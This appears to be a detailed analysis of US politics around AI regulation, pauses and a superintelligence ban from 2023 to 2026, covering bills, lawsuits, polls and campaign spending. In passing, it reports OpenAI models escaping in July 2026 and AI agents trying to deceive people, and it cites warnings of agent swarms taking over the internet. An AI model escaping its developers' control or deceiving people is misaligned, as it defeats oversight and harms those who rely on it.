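The October draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June essay. He wanted the government to authorize and inspect private evaluators, and to stop any model that fell short of high safety standards. The draft removes the license for evaluators and puts the burden of proof on the government in court, at a level few officials could meet before a disaster had begun. An airline regulator with only that power would have to let a new aircraft fly unless it could prove that a crash was imminent. Anthropic may have concluded that a weaker bill could pass a Republican Senate, and after June it also had its own reasons to want a judge to review the administration's decisions about it.

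### The bills compared

| Proposal | What triggers review | What the government could do | Overrides state laws? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | More than 10^26 operations in training | Test the model and fine companies that refuse | No | Introduced in 2025, no floor vote |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | The most advanced capabilities | Block some releases, subject to a court challenge | Yes | Talks stalled in September |
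| Warner's two bills | Dangerous capabilities, in the July bill | See the model for 21 days (July bill) or 45 days (later bill) | Not a stated aim | Cruz blocked the later bill |
| Lieu and Moran | Cost of computing and revenue | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Not a stated aim | Introduced, no floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Size of the developer | Require published safety frameworks | For three years | Trahan has revised it |
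| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Block dangerous models | Not stronger ones | Awaiting the new Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models | Block dangerous models | Not stronger ones | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Refuse approval, without which no release is legal | Not stronger ones | Introduced |
| Anthropic's draft | Advanced models | Ask a court to stop an imminent catastrophe | Some | Anthropic is rewriting it |

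The bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Why none of them passed

Lack of time can't be the main reason the safety bills failed, although senators preferred that explanation. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the tight schedule, and Rick Scott of Florida listed the unfinished budget among the things that came first. But leaders in both parties wanted the Ratepayer Protection Act, and the House found time to pass it almost unanimously in September.

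Opposition from Republican leaders mattered more. Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, and Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police". Johnson decides what reaches the House floor, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A Republican who voted for an approval bill would therefore have defied the president for a measure that was unlikely to become law. Some Republicans still disagreed with Trump, including Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who rejected the president's claim that the danger was a "hoax". But Tillis was retiring, and he still wanted the industry to write the first rules.

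The parties also disagreed about preemption, and this blocked bills that both might otherwise have accepted. Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had warned in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the issue could stop the legislation from passing. Cruz and Thune wanted a federal law to replace the states' rules, and Cantwell would not give those up for a weak standard. Bills that left state laws alone, such as Warner's and Hawley's, had no support from the Republicans who controlled the schedule. Cruz and Klobuchar may have been closer on how much power the government should have over a dangerous model than on whether California should keep its own rules, a question that the scale of public control does not measure.

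The unofficial system also reduced the pressure to pass a statute, because people who believed that officials would stop a dangerous model anyway had less reason to fight over one. Hawley said that the administration was already "doing some of this informally" and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Warner said that, in his experience, Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment". An escaped model and a public warning of human extinction had not been enough to cause one.

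### The five signs in 2023, 2024 and 2026

Public opinion changed less than politicians' positions did. The Pew Research Center found in August 2024 that 58 percent of Americans feared the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent feared it would go too far. In late 2026 a Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent wanted safety guardrails, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Neither poll asked about licenses, and people who want "guardrails" may want something much milder.

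| Sign | 2023 | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who backs it | Blumenthal and Hawley | Romney and four colleagues, for testing | Schiff for licensing, and a few House members of both parties for a power to block |
| How far it has got | A framework without a bill | A bill that expired within weeks | Three bills or drafts, plus an unofficial system that has withdrawn two models |
| What AI companies say | OpenAI and Microsoft ask for licensing | OpenAI fights a weaker bill in California | Anthropic accepts a power to block, and OpenAI wants testing without one |
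| What polls show | Widespread fear of AI | A majority worried about too little regulation | Nearly everyone wants guardrails |
| How opponents answer it | It would protect large companies | It would slow innovation for the sake of speculative dangers | They argue about who tests, who decides and what happens to state laws |

In 2023, licensing was near the edge of the Overton window for both parties. Senators could safely praise it, but their support had not faced organized opposition. By the end of 2024, licensing was outside the window for both parties.

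In December 2026, a law giving the government early access to models was inside the Overton window for Democrats and near its edge for Republicans. A statutory power to block a dangerous model was also inside the window for Democrats. It was near the edge for congressional Republicans, because Cruz and Thune had been willing to negotiate over one such power and Maloy had put her name to another, but Trump still opposed it. Full licensing was near the edge for Democrats, and Schiff was its most prominent sponsor. It remained outside the window for Republicans, although the Republican administration was practicing something close to it and refused to call it licensing.

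## Pausing AI development or banning superintelligence

Under a licensing law, a company could still build a more powerful model and release it once officials approved it. A pause or a ban on superintelligence would stop the company from building it. "Superintelligence" here has its original meaning, not the one the Trump administration uses.

Pausing AI development and banning superintelligence both began far outside the Overton window. In 2023, reporters at the White House laughed at a question about them. By September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies wanted development to slow, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed both a pause and a ban in one bill. Neither chamber of Congress had voted on the bill by December.

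### Three appeals in 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules that outside experts would check. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

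No leading company agreed to pause. In May, Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months, but he made no promise to the letter's signatories. Musk announced a new AI company in July.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. His essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME on March 29, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down their large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and keep lowering the legal limit on computing power for training as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing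 to destroy it with an airstrike.

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die. People in the room laughed, and Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery. Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied that he meant governments enforcing a treaty, but most people remembered the airstrikes.

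On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published the third appeal, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Bengio signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The statement proposed no policy, so executives could sign it without committing to slow their own AI development. But having so many executives sign made it harder for a press secretary to treat the danger as a joke.

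### The 2025 statement

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The prohibition would not affect existing products, whereas the institute's 2023 letter would have stopped work that companies were about to begin.

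The new target attracted a wider range of signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed the statement. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 others later signed. However, none of these prominent Americans had to run for election, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

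### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

News reports differ on when the two lawmakers introduced the bill. MeriTalk and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) give September 3. But the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the legislation as "forthcoming" and at one point called it the "Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act". The sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23 under the first title. It still had no number, according to Roll Call's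 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill combines the top three levels of the scale of public control over frontier AI, as its sponsors' summaries and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describe it:

- Nobody may ever build or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Work on models trained with 10^25 or more operations stops at once. It may resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
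- After the pause, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It must submit its plans before development and get approval before release.
- People who break the law face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution.
- The government seeks agreements with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

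The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill changed during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. A court could have concluded that the ban covered a product already on sale. According to Stan, the bill's text instead covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity.

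Casar also drew attention to a ban on "precursor characteristics", such as an AI's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Such a rule lets officials act before anyone has built a superintelligence, because acting afterward might be too late. But some AI agents had already tried to deceive people in 2026, so a strict reading could outlaw existing models.

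The computing threshold for the pause is a tenth of the one in the state disclosure laws. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would start at roughly the level the 2023 open letter chose. By 2026, however, companies had been selling more powerful models for years. The sponsors were asking the industry to give up far more than the letter had, and for an unknown length of time.

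The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who would choose the new department's leaders. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by approving weak rules. Leaving the department's posts vacant, on purpose or through neglect, would prolong the pause.

### Who supports a ban

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who expects the current path to end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Bannon appeared at the same AI conference as Sanders that month. But Bannon and Hinton had signed a statement that would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public agreed. Sanders's ban has no such condition, so signing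 the statement does not amount to supporting the bill.

The bill had no named sponsors besides Sanders and Casar when they announced it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse it and called for "a more measured approach". Possible Democratic 2028 presidential candidates also chose milder measures. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight. Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries pointed to Trahan's milder legislation.

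Republican leaders were openly hostile to slowing down. The day before the bill appeared, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In the same speech, he said he would call all AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" sounded fake. This makes the bill easy for opponents to misrepresent, since a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on ChatGPT to anyone who uses the word as Trump does.

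### Executives, editorials and YouTubers

According to the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if their models became too dangerous, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Each company would decide for itself when its models had become that dangerous.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading companies prepare a way to stop together. It wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a ‘Pause’ in AI Development*). The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments had to set the rules, not companies acting alone.

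Three months later, after OpenAI's models escaped in July and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the industry's leaders were more direct. On September 11, Cawley (2026) reported in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* that OpenAI's chief scientist said development needed to slow. Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay the next day, and Hassabis, Altman and Musk agreed with him (Isaac, 2026, in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. He thought that even one or two extra years of safety research would greatly reduce the danger (Choe, in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM*).

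None of the four executives asked for a halt. Amodei wrote that after a slowdown "progress will still seem fast", and most of his plan depended on other companies and governments taking part. A politician could quote Amodei in support of a coordinated slowdown, but would find it hard to justify quoting him in support of the Sanders bill.

Some newspapers went further than the executives. A September 17 editorial in The Irish Times (2026), headlined "time for a pause", called for international agreement because the industry could not set its own rules. The Wall Street Journal had published an opinion piece urging a pause a few days earlier. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) describes a New York Times essay of September 11 that put "shut it all down, now" first on a list, as the obvious way to prevent disaster, but rejected it because society had already bet more than a trillion dollars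 on AI. When TIME printed a similar demand from Yudkowsky in 2023, the decision to print it was itself news.

The Team Human campaign took the demand beyond the readers of editorials. It began with YouTube creators, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, who together have more than 300 million subscribers. Their statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's *#TeamHuman* proposes that governments track and guard AI chips as they do the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency verify compliance. The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

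Many of those subscribers follow several of the channels, and few follow a channel for its views on AI. The creators also signed for different reasons. One cites the environment and another cites misinformation, and a treaty on frontier AI would do little about either. Including such varied concerns may help the campaign gather signatures, but a legislator can address them with milder laws on data centers or deepfakes.

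### The lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had found Sanders's bill too drastic in September.

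The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private parties ask a judge to stop a business practice that breaks some other law. To sue under it, they must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, a kind of loss that the California Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case. They describe five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

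- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking is illegal, but no statute prohibits developing artificial general intelligence. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old and flexible legal claim that could cover the remaining practices. Even if the plaintiffs won, a judge might order better security instead of a halt. No court had ruled as of mid-November.

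Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, a blog on AI disputes that cites Reuters, reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. If the report is accurate, Uthmeier got OpenAI to do something close to what the open letter had asked of all AI companies, before any court ruling.

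By contrast, another lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. A law requiring a pause would protect them from that charge, which is one reason a company might prefer a mandatory pause to a voluntary one.

### China and a treaty

The most common objection to a pause is that China would keep going. If American companies paused for longer than their lead over Chinese rivals, they would lose that lead, and someone would still build the dangerous systems. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

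Sanders wants the United States to negotiate a ban with China, and he urged Trump to discuss one with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington the week the bill appeared. He compared the task to Ronald Reagan's talks with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wanted an enforceable deal to end the AI race.

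Reagan's example is partly encouraging, because the treaty he and Gorbachev signed in 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, let each country inspect the other's sites, and won Senate approval by 93 votes to 5. A treaty on AI would also need two thirds of the Senate, including many Republicans, and a conservative president would be the best person to persuade them.

But missiles are much easier to count than training runs, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. Inspectors would need a list of the world's large computing clusters, which they could build from chipmakers' sales records, and access to each site to check how its owners used the chips. China and the United States would both have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive facilities.

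Countries can also reach a narrower agreement that needs no inspectors. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything it wanted to do, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether they would give up a technology that both consider decisive.

### Enforcement, definitions and cost

Matthew Butterick objects to a shutdown even though he is a lawyer suing AI companies over copyright, which gives his objections more weight. He argues that no technology has ever faced a preemptive global ban of this kind. The treaties limiting nuclear weapons came only after decades of competition, and they left the largest arsenals in place.

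There are a few exceptions on a smaller scale. An international protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, but these weapons had attracted far less investment than AI has. Team Human offers the treaty that saved the ozone layer as a model, but manufacturers could replace the chemicals it banned at a tolerable cost. People who believe a superintelligence would cure diseases and win wars have no obvious substitute for it.

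Butterick bases his economic objection on the size of the investment. He thinks no nation would voluntarily make itself poorer by joining a ban, because it would then be vulnerable to a rival that had kept growing. Supporters of a treaty can answer that it would bind the rival too, but this answer works only if each country can detect cheating.

Detection gets harder as the threshold falls. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. It might draw 14 megawatts, including cooling, whereas the largest new data centers need a gigawatt. A low threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but inspectors must look for much smaller sites. Better training methods make this problem worse every year, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a limit that kept falling.

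A pause would also do nothing about powerful models that people have already downloaded. Butterick expects that malicious users would keep using them and perhaps be emboldened. Supporters of a pause mostly fear future systems, so they can accept this objection and still want to stop the next training run. His other objection is harder to answer. He argues that federal law already prohibits hacking and prosecutors have not charged the AI companies, so another law would achieve little under the same administration.

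A ban on superintelligence also needs a definition that a company can apply before it finishes building a model. AI can be far better than any human at mathematics and worse than a child at some practical task, so people will disagree about whether it surpasses humans in "most domains". Testing can settle some of these disputes, but only after the system exists. The computing threshold is clearer, but officials can infer little from it about what the model can do.

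Finally, stopping would delay whatever good the technology might do. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". This is a fair answer for specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took far less than 10^25 operations to train. It is weaker for general models, which scientists also use, and for any cure that only a superintelligence could find. Whether to accept the delay depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and on whether researchers would use the extra time to reduce that risk.

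### What pollsters asked

Support for a pause has been high since the first polls in 2023, but the level depends on the question. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 58 to 61 percent were in favor across several wordings. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, used more neutral wording that spring and found 51 percent in favor and 25 percent opposed. In July, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissioned a YouGov poll that offered a choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up. Slowing down was the choice of 72 percent, and 8 percent chose speeding up.

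| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58 to 61 percent |
| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | Support for a pause, in more neutral terms | 51 percent |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Preference for slowing down over speeding up | 72 percent |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Belief that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, or never be built | 64 percent |
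| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68 percent |

The 2025 result combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superhuman AI once somebody proved it safe. The second group might be satisfied with a licensing law. The 2026 figure, from Team Human, combines support for a pause with support for a ban, so it doesn't show which one people prefer. Data for Progress is a progressive polling firm, and three of the other polls came from groups that work on AI risk or that paid for the questions.

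None of these survey questions mentioned the drawbacks of a pause. Support would probably be lower if they had mentioned falling share prices or China carrying on alone. In the 2025 Gallup survey, most Americans accepted slower development for the sake of safety rules, but a large majority also wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people apparently want both safety rules and an American lead, and a pause might force them to choose.

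### Is a pause "zooming through the Overton window"?

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that organizes protests for a pause in AI development. In June 2026 she wrote in *Overton window shift amnesia* that the idea was "zooming through the Overton window" and that people had already forgotten how impossible it seemed in 2023. AI safety experts in Berkeley had told her that year that a pause was all but impossible and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement.

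Elmore offers three pieces of evidence. Mitt Romney had just called the risk of extinction "our highest and most urgent national priority". The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models the day before, which she describes as a partial pause. David Sacks, who once said "we've got to let the private sector cook", had shared an essay arguing that AI development must stop if executives' warnings are true, with the comment "Yes".

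Each of these is weaker than it sounds. Romney had left the Senate, so he risked nothing with voters. The export controls stopped people from using two models for 19 days but did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. Sacks agreed with a conditional statement, which someone who thinks the warnings are exaggerated could also accept. By late September he was praising voluntary promises at the White House.

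Few members of Congress have backed a pause or a ban. Two of the 535 members sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act when it was introduced. The data center moratorium, an indirect pause, had somewhat more support in the House, but Sanders introduced it alone in the Senate (U.S. Senate, 2026). No committee or chamber has voted to pause AI or ban superintelligence, and the stronger bills of December 2026 concern government approval of models. Those bills and the superintelligence ban expire in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

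The disagreement is partly about definitions. Elmore describes the window as the range of "thinkable thoughts". By that standard she was right when she wrote, and more clearly right by September. Her case is weaker by the electoral definition, because few politicians had tried supporting a pause.

Unlike same-sex marriage, her comparison, a pause on AI had majority support in its first polls. Only about a quarter of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1996, according to Gallup, and politicians changed their positions as the public did. On AI, most of the movement since the first polls has been among executives, journalists and a few legislators, who have come to support part of what the public already favored. The remaining legislators may doubt that voters who want a pause care enough to punish them for doing nothing.

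### The five signs applied

| Sign | Pause on frontier AI development | Ban on superintelligence | Treaty with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who backs it | Sanders and Casar, with Florida's Republican attorney general seeking limits on one company | Sanders and Casar in Congress, Hinton and Bannon outside it | Sanders for a ban, Khanna for inspections and standards |
| How far it has got | A bill without a vote, and a pending lawsuit | The same bill and lawsuit | AI safety was on the agenda for Trump's talks with Xi, without a treaty text |
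| What AI companies say | Their leaders want a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic wants the option of a pause | No leading company has endorsed the bill | Amodei wants global coordination that includes authoritarian governments |
| What polls show | Between 51 and 61 percent in favor in 2023 | 64 percent against building superhuman AI before it is proven safe, or ever | Most Americans want the United States to stay ahead |
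| How opponents answer it | China would take the lead | Nobody can define it, and too much money is at stake | Trump rejects "globalist" control, and others doubt that inspectors could catch cheating |

In December 2026 a mandatory pause was outside the Overton window for Republicans in Congress and for most Democrats, although a progressive in a safe seat could support one. A voluntary slowdown was much safer for Democrats, who could quote the heads of AI companies.

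A ban on superintelligence was also outside the window for Republicans in Congress, despite Bannon's support, and was untested among Democrats. A ban should be easier to defend than a pause because it would not take away any existing product. But the only federal bill combines the two, so legislators cannot support the ban without also supporting the pause.

A limited agreement with China on safety standards was within the Overton window for Democrats and near its edge for Republicans, who would support one if Trump signed it. A treaty to stop AI development was outside the window for Republicans, and it could not get the required two-thirds vote in the Senate without them.

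## Campaign money, public opinion and the 2026 elections

The 2026 elections offered a chance to see whether backing AI regulation loses politicians votes, as it would if the policy lay outside the Overton window. Well-funded groups campaigned on both sides. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates.

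Donors complicate the test because they can punish a politician too. A legislator might avoid a popular AI bill for fear that an AI company's investors would pay for an opponent's advertisements.

### Two networks

The network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to federal filings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

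Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to oppose the industry's critics and support its allies. Its arm Think Big backs Democrats, and another arm, American Mission, backs Republicans. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, points out that an affiliated nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors.

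Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and support stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs it. It also has one arm for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

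Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Despite the restriction, Anthropic's donation can still increase campaign spending, because a group that can pay for its lobbying with Anthropic's money has more of its other money left for campaigns.

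The networks also chose candidates differently. After the early primaries, Irwin wrote in *What the first AI elections tell us* that Public First picked candidates it liked and tried to help them win, while Leading the Future mostly backed people who were going to win anyway.

### Advertisements about something else

Few of the networks' advertisements were about AI policy. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The ad never explicitly mentioned AI, though it praised investment in technology to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois, ads praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act, according to Political Bytes (2026), a news digest.

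Campaign consultants choose subjects they think will win votes, so they evidently did not expect AI to win many. Their choice also makes the results harder to interpret, because a voter who supported Gober after seeing the ad was not expressing an opinion on state AI laws.

### The Bores race

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. He was running for an open House seat in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the June primary would decide the winner. The group had opposed the original bill and accepted the weaker version that became law, but it still called Bores's views extreme, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

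Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total from all the super PACs that favored AI safety rules at $19 million. Bores's rivals repeated the charge that Bores was a pawn in a fight between two companies. Bores replied that the dispute was between people who wanted to regulate AI and people who did not.

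Neither network could show that its ads were working. In March each gave a poll to the news site Transformer, whose article *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Bores led in Public First's poll but not in Leading the Future's.

On June 23 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher told supporters that he would not take his cues from either AI company. But he had cosponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on data centers. Before the vote, Carson had said that "we win either way" and that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too".

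The two leading candidates both supported AI regulation, so the race could not show whether voters punish candidates for supporting it. It was a better test of whether donors can punish them, but the result is unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had brought the campaign within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said Bores's supporters were making excuses. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said in a news story that Encode AI reposted.

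Both have a point. The attacks made Bores nationally known, but so did $15 million of advertising in his favor, and little-known candidates often start in single digits. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen him as a successor, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Leading the Future spent $8 million, and however much that affected the result, Lasher supported the same law as Bores.

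On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose disclosure bill had failed after the White House opposed it, won a state Senate race. He had campaigned against AI companies' political money. One race is a small sample, but it shows that a Republican could defy the president on AI and win.

### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

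The table below lists competitive races in which AI groups spent money during the primary or the general election. It combines figures from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Besides the two networks, it includes Building the Future, which supports data centers; the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules; and the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group.

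| Race | What AI groups spent | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and Building the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
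| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Florida 25th District | Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
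| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |

Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. A Democrat ran in ten of the eleven races and won all ten, whichever network was on the Democrat's side. Public First's Republicans lost in Alabama and Florida, and Leading the Future's lost in Montana and South Carolina. In the eleventh race, in Nebraska, Ricketts ran against an independent. Evans lost in Colorado seven weeks after the House passed his Ratepayer Protection Act.

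### Why a few races cannot show cause

According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. This record doesn't show how much the group's support helped. If each of the 26 candidates who had faced voters already had a 95 percent chance of winning, about 25 would have won without it.

Fairshake's record in the 2026 campaign, including primaries, shows how large this effect can be. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the crypto group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

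Losses are equally hard to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults in July, and 42 percent of the voters among them called their vote for Congress a vote against Trump. Other wealthy donors also did badly on election night. Gioino (2026) reported in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

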